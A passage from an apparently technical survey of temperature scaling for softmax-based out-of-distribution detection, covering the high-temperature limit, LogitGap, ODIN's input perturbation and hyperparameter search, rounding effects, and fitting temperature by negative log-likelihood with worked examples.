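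The expansion is reliable only when T is large compared with the gaps. In the worked example, A has U1 = 6.5 and U2 = 49, while B has U1 = 3.5 and U2 = 12.25. The expansion therefore predicts a tie at T = 6.1, but the true tie is at T = 1.09. It explains the order that inputs settle into at high temperatures, but it predicts the order poorly between T = 1 and T = 5.

### Why the benefit levels off

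Liang, Li and Srikant also proved that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows. Their proof replaces the MSP with a rescaled version that keeps its order:

V = T (K − 1/MSP) = Σ_j T (1 − exp(−g_j/T))

At high temperatures, the MSP approaches 1/K for every input, but V still differs between inputs. Each of its terms approaches g_j, so V approaches the sum of the gaps, (K − 1) U1. If we set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs have a larger sum of gaps, the share of familiar inputs that V accepts approaches 95% as T grows. The share of OOD inputs it accepts approaches a fixed number that depends only on how U1 is distributed in the two groups. This assumes that inputs don't pile up exactly at the threshold. The detection error is a weighted average of the two error rates, so it also approaches a constant.

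The same formula shows how fast this happens. Each term of V falls short of its gap by at most g_j²/(2T). For a gap of 10, the shortfall is at most 0.5 at T = 100 and 0.05 at T = 1,000. With gaps of the size reported for CIFAR-10, raising T above 100 changes little, which agrees with the experiments.

The proof shows that the error levels off as T increases, but not at what value. For some data, that value is higher than the error at T = 1.

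### When the reason fails

The argument for high temperatures depends on unfamiliar images having less variation among the logits below the largest than familiar images with the same mean gap. This is doubtful when the new classes closely resemble the training classes. To test such a case, Liang, Li and Srikant randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 as OOD data. They compared the network's logits for an apple, which it had learned, and a red pepper, which it had not. The two sets of logits were very similar, and in each, the second and third largest were close to the largest. Since both images have a similar mix of small and large gaps, weighting the gaps differently does little to separate them.

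Their choice of settings fits this. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000, combined with various strengths of image alteration, on held-out examples of each OOD dataset. The best temperature was 1,000 for most datasets, but 1 for the 20 held-out classes on all three networks they tested. Because they tuned the two settings together, these results don't isolate the effect of temperature, but they do show that a higher temperature isn't always better.

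### LogitGap and the mean logit gap

In October 2025, Liang, Hou and colleagues proposed LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and each of the others. This average is U1, so LogitGap computed over all classes ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does in the limit of high temperature.

The paper's practical addition is to average over only the N largest logits:

LogitGap-topN = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j=2..N} (z_(1) − z_(j))

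where z_(1) is the largest logit, z_(2) the next, and so on. The reasoning is that with many classes most of the logits belong to things that look nothing like the image, and these add noise. With N = 2 the score is the top-two gap, and with N = K it is the full mean gap. N therefore spans the same two limits as the temperature, but with a sharp cut-off in place of weights that decline gradually.

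N defaults to 20% of the classes when there are many and 50% when there are few. An adaptive version chooses N using 100 familiar images. It mixes the features of pairs of these images and adds noise to imitate unfamiliar inputs, then picks the N at which the runner-up logits of the imitations most exceed those of the familiar images. On ImageNet this gave N = 88. Using real OOD images instead would have given 90 to 110, with nearly the same detection results.

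The table compares AUROC averaged over several OOD datasets. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify images when given a list of class names. ImageNet-100 contains 100 of ImageNet's classes.

| Network and familiar data | MSP | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 77.15% | 79.23% |
| CLIP, ImageNet-100 | 90.35% | 91.44% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 89.83% | 90.62% |
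| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.60% | 80.28% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.62% | 84.65% |

The gains are consistent but modest, and on the ImageNet ResNet the difference is negligible.

For CLIP, LogitGap's gain over the MSP appears to come entirely from dropping classes. Liang, Hou and colleagues varied N on ImageNet and reported FPR95 for three sets of images from outside its classes. With nearly all 1,000 classes included, LogitGap and the MSP both accepted 79.7%, 75.9% and 81.0% of the OOD images. With about a fifth of the classes, LogitGap's figures fell to 76.8%, 72.5% and 76.4%. The high-temperature limit predicts the match at large N. A temperature of 1 is already high for CLIP because its logits are similarities between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2.

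A test on 25 familiar and 25 unfamiliar kinds of sound does not fully fit this account. The MSP had an FPR95 of 26.4%, or 27.9% when restricted to the top five classes, while LogitGap over the top five had 17.5%. The restriction did not help the MSP, so the way the two scores weight the five gaps must matter as well. Perhaps the softmax in this test was further from its high-temperature limit.

### A guarantee that does not hold

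Liang, Hou and colleagues also state in their Theorem 4.1 that LogitGap accepts no more OOD inputs than the MSP does if the logits lie between −1 and 1 and T exceeds 2(K − 1).

Such a comparison is fair only if both detectors accept the same share of familiar inputs. Otherwise the one with the stricter threshold wins automatically. The paper mentions the usual practice of accepting 95%, but the proof never uses it. Instead it replaces every input's sum of gaps with the largest possible value, 2(K − 1), and arrives at the requirement

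λ_L ≥ 2(K − 1) λ_M

where λ_L is the threshold for LogitGap and λ_M the one for the MSP. In the proof LogitGap divides the sum of gaps by K, so it can never exceed 2(K − 1)/K. The MSP is never below 1/K, so λ_M must be above 1/K if it is to reject anything in normal use. It follows that λ_L must be above 2(K − 1)/K, which no input can reach. The requirement holds only for a LogitGap detector that rejects every input, familiar ones included. That detector does accept no OOD inputs, but it is useless.

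A small example contradicts the theorem once the thresholds are matched. Suppose there are three classes and T = 5, which is above 2(K − 1) = 4. Every familiar input has the logits (1, 0, 0), and every OOD input has (1, 0.99, −1). The MSP is 0.379 for the familiar inputs and 0.375 for the OOD inputs. Their mean gaps are 1 and 1.005, so LogitGap scores the OOD inputs higher. Any LogitGap threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs therefore accepts every OOD input, while an MSP threshold between 0.375 and 0.379 accepts every familiar input and no OOD inputs.

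As the temperature T goes to infinity, the MSP and LogitGap rank inputs in the same order, so any difference between the detectors disappears. In the three-class example, the MSP makes the same mistake as LogitGap once T is above roughly 100. The paper instead says that LogitGap's advantage grows with the temperature. This disagreement does not affect the measured gains in the table, which come from experiments and, at least for CLIP, depend on the choice of N.

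### What temperature does within one input

For a single input, raising the temperature T spreads out the class probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that for any k, the combined probability of the k most likely classes falls or stays the same, a property called majorisation. The top probability therefore falls, and entropy and most other common measures of uncertainty rise. Entropy changes at a rate proportional to the variance of the logits, weighted by the current class probabilities.

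Some inputs' MSPs fall faster than others, and this is how inputs change places. A lemma in the same paper gives the speed. Let β = 1/T. The rate at which ln MSP changes with β is the largest logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits, or in terms of gaps

d ln MSP / dβ = Σ_j p_j g_j

If two inputs have the same MSP, raising T lowers it less for the one with the smaller weighted gap, so that input moves ahead. In the worked example, A and B tie at T = 1.09 with an MSP of 0.861. A moves ahead as T rises further because its weighted gap is 0.29, compared with 0.49 for B. Almost all of A's remaining probability is on a class only 2 logits behind the top one.

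Mattei and Loureiro characterise temperature scaling in two other ways. First, if the original distribution has a single most likely class and no class with zero probability, the rescaled distribution is the closest to it in Kullback–Leibler divergence among all distributions with a given entropy. Second, temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment that never changes a prediction. Any method that multiplies the list of logits by a matrix and adds constants, and preserves the leading class for every possible list of logits, gives the same probabilities as temperature scaling at some temperature.

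The result about linear adjustments restricts calibration more than detection, because in calibration the adjusted probabilities usually replace the originals. A detector can take the label from the original logits and compute its score from anything else, so a score that weights the classes differently need not reduce accuracy.

### Rounding at both ends

The limits assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Lowering the temperature makes R smaller, so more inputs tie at exactly 1, as described earlier. When there is one close rival, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once g_min/T exceeds about 7.6 in standard 16-bit arithmetic, 16.6 in 32-bit and 36.7 in 64-bit. Halving the temperature doubles g_min/T, so in a search that includes temperatures below 1, these ties can make low temperatures look worse than they are.

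*How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) proves that once the top probability has rounded to 1, a further increase in the largest logit has no effect on it. The most confident inputs are the ones that lose their order. Jaeger and colleagues, whose 32-bit result for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 appears above, found the same effect with other data and at other precisions. AUROC is again for separating correct predictions from errors:

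| Network and data | Precision | Scores affected by rounding | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-based (BREEDS) | 16-bit | 80.2% | 72.7% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-based (BREEDS) | 32-bit | 52.6% | 88.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-based (BREEDS) | 64-bit | 0.4% | 94.4% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit | 41.5% | 92.0% |
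| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 1.5% | 93.7% |

The convolutional network is less confident, so 32-bit arithmetic barely degrades its results. Ties also make results harder to reproduce. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes this problem in document-ranking systems. When the scoring function runs in 16-bit formats, documents with different underlying values receive the same score, and an evaluation that ignores ties may give unpredictable results.

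Using −ln R as the score also makes it possible to distinguish inputs whose MSPs would all round to 1, without changing the temperature. This quantity ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does, and a program can compute it from the losing classes alone, without adding R to 1.

High temperatures have the opposite problem, because every score approaches 1/K. With ten classes, the MSP is roughly 0.1 + 0.09 × U1/T. At T = 1,000, a difference of one logit in the mean gap U1 changes the score by only 0.00009. Neighbouring 16-bit numbers near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart, so differences in the mean gap of less than about 0.7 can disappear. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about 0.0001, although errors in the exponentials and their sum raise it. Computing the mean logit gap directly gives the high-temperature order without this problem, and requires no softmax or choice of temperature.

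## Choosing the temperature with example outliers

The most direct way to choose a temperature is to try several on examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs and keep the one that works best. Liang and colleagues did this in 2017 for their detector ODIN, which combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. Many later papers compare new detectors with ODIN, often with ODIN's temperature fixed at 1,000.

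### The ODIN algorithm

ODIN works with any trained classifier and has three settings: the temperature T, a step size ε and a threshold δ. It handles an image x as follows.

1. Run the classifier on x and note the predicted class.
2. Divide the logits by T and compute the probability of that class.
3. Find out, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would raise this probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the answer for all pixels at once.
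4. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the probability.
5. Run the classifier on the altered image, divide the new logits by T, and take the highest probability as the score.
6. Accept x as in-distribution if the score is above δ, and otherwise reject it.

With S(x; T) for the highest probability, the altered image is

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇_x ln S(x; T))

where ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the pixels and "sign" keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 for each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest step that Liang and colleagues tried, 0.004, is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, too little for a person to notice. The altered image serves only for the score, and the label still comes from the original.

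ODIN changes the pixels slightly to raise the probability of the class the network already predicts, which reverses an adversarial attack that lowers the probability of the correct class. Because ODIN uses the predicted class, it needs no correct label, but it does need a second run of the network and a backward pass for each image. Changing the temperature alone adds almost no computation.

### Why the step might help

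The step raises the score of nearly every image, so it helps only if it raises familiar images more. For a small ε,

ln S(x̃; T) ≈ ln S(x; T) + ε ‖∇_x ln S(x; T)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Each pixel value moves by ε and contributes ε times its own slope, so the score rises most for images on which it is most sensitive to the pixels.

Liang and colleagues measured this sensitivity on a DenseNet they had trained on CIFAR-10. It tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for images from most of the OOD sets, even among images with the same score. The step could therefore separate images that had the same score under temperature scaling alone.

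At a high temperature the formula becomes simpler. The score then ranks images by U1, the mean logit gap, and the step changes it to

U1(x̃) ≈ U1(x) + ε ‖∇_x U1(x)‖₁

Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a mean gap of 8, and their slopes add up to 1,000 for the familiar image and 400 for the unfamiliar one. A step of 0.0014 raises the gaps to 9.4 and 8.56, so the familiar image now has the larger gap, as it should. A temperature of 1,000 makes the gradient of ln S much smaller, but the step stays the same size because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

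The argument depends on unfamiliar images having smaller slopes, a tendency that has been measured but isn't mathematically guaranteed. When their slopes are larger, the step makes detection worse. The approximation also fails for large steps, and Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse when ε was too big.

### The search and its winners

Liang and colleagues tried all 210 combinations of ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000) and 21 evenly spaced step sizes from 0 to 0.004. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images at random, picked the combination with the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested it on the remaining images.

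Of the ten candidate temperatures, they selected only the lowest, 1, and the highest, 1,000. Their tables list the selected temperatures for three networks, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes, and tested against seven or eight OOD sets. Of these 66 selections, 55 are 1,000 and 11 are 1.

The best temperature in a search is less informative when it falls at the end of the range than in the middle. The order of inputs hardly changes above T = 100, so a win for T = 1,000 shows little more than that high temperatures worked best. With results so close, 200 or 500 should sometimes have won by chance, so Liang and colleagues may have chosen 1,000 whenever high temperatures did equally well. Where T = 1 won, the best temperature may have been below 1, since the search included nothing lower.

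The best step size varied more. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0014 on six of the seven OOD sets and 0 on the seventh. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038. Some of the step sizes listed for the other two networks, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, are not among the 21 values the paper describes, so the actual search must have been finer in places.

### What ODIN gained in 2017

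The table gives some of the results. LSUN is a collection of photographs of ten kinds of scene. "Cropped" images are 32-by-32-pixel patches cut from larger pictures, and "resized" images are whole pictures shrunk to that size. CIFAR-80 and CIFAR-20 are the known and unknown parts of the CIFAR-100 split described earlier.

| Network and familiar data | OOD images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ODIN | T | ε |
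|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% | 1,000 | 0.0014 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.7% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 35.0% | 21.8% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet-40-4, CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 34.6% | 23.0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 82.2% | 44.3% | 1,000 | 0.0022 |
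| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 1 | 0.0028 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-80 | CIFAR-20 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 1 | 0.0002 |

The first row is the paper's best-known result. The three rows for cropped LSUN show the effect of temperature more clearly, because the best step size there was 0, so the whole gain came from raising T to 1,000. This removed more than three-quarters of the false acceptances for the DenseNet but only about a third for the two Wide ResNets, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.

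In the last two rows T stayed at 1, so the whole gain came from the step. The gain was very large for noise and very small for the 20 unknown classes. The two Wide ResNets gained about as little on those classes (80.4% to 78.3%, and 82.4% to 78.4%). With all of CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR95 only from 81.8% to 81.4%. Swapping the two datasets gave a larger drop, from 57.1% to 47.2%.

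Liang and colleagues related the difficulty of detection to the statistical distance between the image collections, measured by maximum mean discrepancy. The cropped sets were 0.41 to 0.43 from CIFAR-100, and the DenseNet's FPR95 on them was about 17%. The resized sets were only 0.09 to 0.12 away, and the FPR95 rose to between 44% and 50%. CIFAR-20 was the closest to its familiar counterpart, at 0.057, and the hardest to detect. ODIN therefore helped least with near-OOD images.

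The choice of measure also affects how large the gains look. In the first row of the table, FPR95 fell by a factor of eight, while AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. A search that minimises FPR95 can even make the overall ranking slightly worse by another measure. On one Wide ResNet, FPR95 for resized TinyImageNet fell from 45.6% to 25.5%, but the area under the precision-recall curve, with ID images as the positive class, dropped from 89.7% to 89.0%.

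Some of the test images were also too easy to identify as out-of-distribution. Zhang and colleagues leave the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets out of their benchmark because the resizing left obvious artifacts. A detector can do well on such images by reacting to the artifacts rather than to an unfamiliar subject.

### Tuning on the outliers used for testing

ODIN's settings for each OOD dataset were tuned on 1,000 images from that dataset, separate from the test images. A developer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive cannot tune this way. Zhang and colleagues count ODIN among several detectors tuned on test outliers, a practice they say leads to overoptimistic results.

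Liang and colleagues argued that the choice of tuning outliers appeared to be unimportant. They tested this by tuning on each of seven OOD sets and measuring FPR95 on all seven. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, every tuning set except cropped LSUN gave identical results.

| Test images | MSP | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN | ODIN tuned on any of the other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
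| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scenes, resized) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Tuning on a mismatched outlier set roughly doubled the false acceptance rate in several cases, for example from 7.5% to 14.9% on resized TinyImageNet. The mismatched settings still did far better than plain MSP.

The table also suggests that most of ODIN's improvement on this network came from temperature rather than the step. In the main experiments, tuning on cropped LSUN selected T = 1,000 with no step, and tuning on each of the other six sets selected T = 1,000 with a step of 0.0014. If the same settings were selected here, as the identical results suggest, the middle column shows the effect of temperature alone, which lowered FPR95 by 23 to 31 points. Adding the step lowered it by another 2 to 7 points on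 four of the sets but raised it by almost 6 on cropped LSUN.

Settings tuned on one outlier set transferred less well to another on the larger Wide ResNet. The plain MSP had an FPR95 of 35.0% on cropped LSUN. Tuning on cropped LSUN itself lowered this to 21.8%, but tuning on resized TinyImageNet lowered it only to 31.3%, losing nearly three-quarters of the gain.

These experiments only partly support the reply. They cover only CIFAR-10, where tuning on any of the seven OOD sets had given T = 1,000 in the main experiments. They therefore show the effect of tuning the step size on the wrong outliers, but not the effect of tuning the temperature on them. The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 would have been a harder test, because tuning on either noise set gave T = 1 and tuning on any of the photograph sets gave T = 1,000, the opposite end of the range. The experiments also leave out near-OOD classes,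 for which T = 1 had worked best.

Liang and colleagues also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and found that FPR95 stabilized above 1,000. This is plausible given sampling error. If the true FPR95 is 5%, an estimate from 200 outliers has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and an estimate from 1,000 has one of about 0.7. At an FPR95 of 45%, which is more typical of hard outliers, 1,000 images still leave a standard error of 1.6 points. More images from the same source reduce this error but don't help with outliers of a different kind.

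### Tests with a third dataset

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tested detectors on different outliers from the ones used to tune them. Each test uses three datasets. The detector is tuned on familiar images and one set of outliers, then has to tell new familiar images from a second set of outliers. The researchers tested all 308 compatible combinations of seven image datasets and two kinds of noise, and searched ODIN's settings over the original range.

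They trained a network directly to tell familiar images from the first set of outliers. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on the third, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the first outliers, the more a test with only two datasets overstated its accuracy.

ODIN performed best on the larger and more realistic images, ahead of the plain MSP, so its advantage did not depend entirely on seeing the test outliers in advance. But its average accuracy on these images was below 80% when half were familiar and half unfamiliar. Shafaei and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was ready for use on images of this size and realism.

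Their accuracy figures are not directly comparable with FPR95, because each method's threshold was also chosen using the first set of outliers, whereas FPR95 uses a threshold based on familiar images alone. If the first outliers are noise with very low scores, a low threshold separates them perfectly from familiar images, but it may accept photographs of new classes even when these generally score lower than familiar images. Low accuracy can therefore come from a bad threshold as well as a bad temperature. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) used a similar design but also reported AUROC, which avoids this problem. It tuned ODIN on one outlier set at a time and averaged the results over all the others, with five separately trained networks in each case.

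Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice of tuning outliers could change both how well other detectors performed and which one performed best. They compared three substitutes for real outliers: Gaussian noise, familiar images with adversarial changes, and classes hidden from the network during training. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers, a detector with three settings to tune reached an AUROC of 71.8% after tuning on noise and 86.2% after tuning on hidden classes. A nearest-neighbour score with one setting stayed at about 89.6% whatever the tuning set.

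Not every detector with only one setting is as stable. ReAct, which caps unusually large features and has one setting, went from 69.8% to 78.2% when CIFAR-100 was familiar and CIFAR-10 was not. Temperature without the input step is also a single setting, but Mondal and colleagues did not test temperature.

The hidden classes are an attractive source of example outliers because a developer always has them. The developer removes some classes at random, trains a new network on the rest, and treats the removed classes as outliers. After repeating this with other random choices, the developer applies the setting that works best on average to the original network. For CIFAR-10, Mondal and colleagues removed between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number, so they had to train 50 networks.

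ODIN's results show a weakness in choosing the temperature with hidden classes. In the CIFAR-80 experiment, tuning on hidden classes gave T = 1, while tuning the same networks on scene photographs gave T = 1,000. Hidden classes are near-OOD images, so they lead to a temperature suited to that kind of image. The networks trained without them also have fewer classes than the original, which may change the best temperature.

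### Fixed settings and separate validation sets

Many later researchers skipped the search and kept the temperature of 1,000. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) used it for all the ODIN results in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. On ImageNet they left out the input step because it did not help, so their comparison shows the effect of temperature alone on large images. Averaged over four OOD sets, T = 1,000 lowered FPR95 from 77.0% to 73.0% for a ResNet and from 64.5% to 53.2% for a DenseNet. AUROC rose by 3.3 and 4.9 points, respectively. These gains required no outliers for tuning, but they are much smaller than the DenseNet's gains on CIFAR-10.

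On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues used T = 1,000 with a fixed step of 0.004. The average FPR95 improved from 82.7% to 73.4%, but on photographs of house numbers FPR95 rose from 86.3% to 94.8% and AUROC fell from 72.6% to 66.9%. The step size may partly explain the worse results, since 0.004 is larger than any step Liang and colleagues selected.

Later papers have copied such fixed values, not always accurately. *Catalyst* (2026) uses T = 1,000 with steps of 0.004 for CIFAR and 0.0015 for ImageNet, and describes them as the best values from the original publication. Neither step is among the best values listed there, and the original experiments did not include a network trained on ImageNet. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) sets the step to 0.0014 but gives the usual equivalent for pixel values between 0 and 1 as 1.4/255, or about 0.0055, which is almost four times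 as large. A temperature is easier to copy than a step size because it does not depend on how a program scales its pixels, though it does depend on the size of the network's logits.

A study can have a good reason not to tune the temperature. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) keeps T = 1,000 and a step of 0.0014 because the original search requires labelled outliers, which the paper's test design does not allow. The result is a fair test of a detector with those settings, but it may understate how well ODIN could perform if tuned on suitable examples.

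Zhang and colleagues set aside separate outliers for tuning. For CIFAR, they used 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear among the test outliers. For ImageNet, they used 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs. An automatic search picks the settings with the best AUROC on these images and held-out in-distribution images. This removes the overlap in classes, but the test sets include other images from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, so settings that happen to suit the look of these collections still have an advantage.

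Newer detectors use the same validation sets. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tuned several of them by AUROC, separately for each of ten ImageNet networks. For one method, the best value of its single setting varied from 3 to 100 across the networks, which is a reason to repeat the search for every new network. Five of the ten best values were again at the top of the range.

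A recent search over ODIN's settings gave a very different answer from the original. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) tried temperatures of 1, 10 and 100 with steps of 0, 0.001 and 0.002, and selected the pair with the best AUROC. The best step was 0 in all four cases, and the best temperature was 1 in three of them and 10 in the other. ODIN with T = 1 and no step is the MSP. The "unfamiliar" images were new photographs of ImageNet's own classes, some in unusual settings, so the result concerns covariate shift and does not contradict the gains on new classes. It does show that 1,000 is not a safe default for every kind of shift.

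### A procedure for the search

A developer who has example outliers can avoid most of these problems. The following procedure tunes only the temperature of a classifier with at least three classes.

1. Divide the held-out familiar images into three parts: one for choosing T, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test.
2. Collect several sets of tuning outliers from different sources, and include near-OOD images if new inputs may resemble the known classes. Reserve other sources, with other classes, for the final test. Check both groups for images that really show a known class, and for artifacts from cropping or shrinking.
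3. Run the network once on every image and save the logits. All temperatures can then use the same saved logits.
4. Try temperatures on a roughly logarithmic scale that starts below 1, such as 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Add the two limits, the top-two gap and the mean logit gap. Rank by −ln R in 64-bit arithmetic to avoid ties.
5. Compute AUROC and FPR95 for each tuning set separately, then average over the sets. If all the outliers went into one pool, the largest set would dominate the choice.
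6. Plot the results against T. If the best value is at the end of the range, extend the range or use the corresponding logit gap. If the sets favour opposite ends, no single temperature suits them all, and the developer has to decide which kind of outlier matters most.
7. Check whether the choice carries over. Leave out one outlier set, choose T with the others, and compare the result on the omitted set with T = 1. Repeat this for every set. Resample the images many times to see how much the difference varies by chance, and keep T = 1 if there is no reliable gain.
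8. Set the threshold at the chosen temperature, using the second part of the familiar images and no outliers.
9. Run the final test once, on the reserved images, and report the results for T = 1 next to those for the chosen temperature. If the detector also uses an input step, report its effect separately.

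## Choosing the temperature from in-distribution data

A developer with no example outliers can still fit a temperature to held-out in-distribution data. The standard method comes from calibration, so it aims for accurate probabilities on in-distribution inputs. The resulting temperature may or may not work well for detecting outliers.

### Minimising the negative log-likelihood

Guo and colleagues freeze the trained network, compute its logits for held-out labelled examples, and choose the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

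NLL(T) = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_true(x_i; T)

The sum runs over the n held-out examples. Confident errors add a lot to it. A true class with a probability of 90% adds 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9. Raising T reduces the amount added by confident errors but increases the amount added by correct predictions, and the best T balances these two effects.

The temperature is fitted with the same loss used to train most classifiers, but on held-out data. This second fit is needed because a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by enlarging the gaps between logits. Guo and colleagues saw the consequences on CIFAR-100, where the held-out NLL got worse late in training even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The best temperature rose throughout training.

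For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, fitting a single temperature reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which instead fits a 100-by-100 matrix and 100 constants, overfitted the held-out examples and increased the gap to 25.5%.

### Why there is a single best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of β = 1/T. Writing z_ik for the logit of class k on example i,

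NLL = (1/n) Σ_i [ln Σ_k exp(β z_ik) − β z_i,true]

The slope of this function with respect to β is

(1/n) Σ_i [Σ_k p_ik z_ik − z_i,true]

and its second derivative is the average variance of the logits, weighted by the current class probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the NLL is convex in β and has no false minima where a search could get stuck.

At the minimum the slope is zero. The average logit of the true class then equals the average logit expected under the model, which weights each class's logit by its probability. Subtracting both from the largest logit gives the same condition in terms of gaps:

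average of g_true = average of Σ_j p_j g_j

Here g_true is how far the true class's logit lies below the largest one. It is zero for every correct prediction, so the left side depends only on the number of held-out errors and the size of g_true for each. The right side is the weighted gap that determines how fast the MSP changes with temperature, and it grows with T. The fitted temperature is therefore higher for a network that makes more errors or whose errors have a larger g_true.

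Mattei and Loureiro show that the minimum is unique if the network makes at least one error on the held-out data. The minimum lies at a positive β if the true class's logit also exceeds the mean of all the logits, on average over the set, as it does for practically any trained classifier. With no errors, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero. A classifier that is 99% accurate has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 images, and the fit would then make it as overconfident as possible. Mattei and Loureiro mention requiring T to be at least 1 or slightly smoothing the labels as remedies.

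### Finding it in practice

The pytorch-ood library, a collection of OOD detectors, includes temperature scaling in its MSP detector. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.softmax*, the default is T = 1, which gives the plain MSP unless the user sets or fits a temperature. The code fits the temperature by minimising the NLL with L-BFGS, which uses recent slopes to estimate how the loss curves and how far to step. With one parameter, L-BFGS roughly draws a straight line through the last two slopes and steps to the point where the line reaches zero. The detector returns minus the MSP, so higher values mean less familiar inputs.

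Almost any optimiser works. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps of another gradient method, which took a fraction of a second. Bisection is the simplest method. The slope only rises with β, so a program can repeatedly halve the search interval, keeping the half in which the slope changes sign.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a typical code listing, which runs L-BFGS on T itself, starting from 1.5. The NLL is not convex in T, but it has only one minimum. Too large a step could make T negative, which would reverse the order of the classes. Searching over log T prevents this.

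### A worked example

Suppose a ten-class network gives every held-out input one logit of 8 and nine logits of 0, and 90% of its predictions are correct. Its confidence at T = 1 is e^8/(e^8 + 9), or 99.7%, far above its accuracy.

The true class has a logit of 8 for nine inputs in ten and 0 for the rest, an average of 7.2. The logit expected under the model is 8 times the MSP. These are equal when the MSP is 7.2/8 = 90%, so

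exp(8/T) / (exp(8/T) + 9) = 0.9

exp(8/T) = 81

T = 8 / ln 81 = 1.82

| Temperature | MSP | True-class logit, average | Logit expected under the model | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 7.2 | 7.98 | 0.803 |
| 1.82 | 90.0% | 7.2 | 7.20 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 61.5% | 7.2 | 4.92 | 0.752 |

Fitting T takes little data. With 1,000 held-out examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. An error of that size in either direction would move T only to 1.78 or 1.86.

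Another way to set T is to match the average confidence to the accuracy. In this example, that gives the same T as the NLL fit because every input has the same logits, but on real data the two temperatures generally differ. Mattei and Loureiro report that this method, which Clarté and colleagues proposed in 2023, is competitive with the NLL fit and can beat it on synthetic tasks.

### Why the fitted temperature may not suit detection

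The NLL is computed only on in-distribution data, so the fitted temperature is 1.82 regardless of which out-of-distribution inputs the detector later receives. Suppose the out-of-distribution inputs each have one logit of 5 and nine of 0. The gaps between their largest logit and the others are all smaller than those of the in-distribution inputs, so they score lower at every temperature, and AUROC is 100% with or without the fit.

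Suppose instead that the outliers each have one logit of 12, one of 6 and eight of 0. At T = 1.82 their MSP is 95.4%, compared with 90% for the familiar inputs, so AUROC is 0%. Below about T = 0.91 the order reverses and AUROC rises to 100%. The held-out data and the fitted temperature are the same in both cases. Real outliers are less uniform than these, but we can't tell from the familiar data which kind the model will encounter.

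One clear advantage of fitting the temperature for detection is that it removes the effect of the logits' arbitrary scale. If a network's logits were all ten times larger, the fitted temperature would also be ten times larger and every score would stay the same. With a fixed temperature, whether 1 or 1,000, the scores would change.

### Fitted values are close to 1

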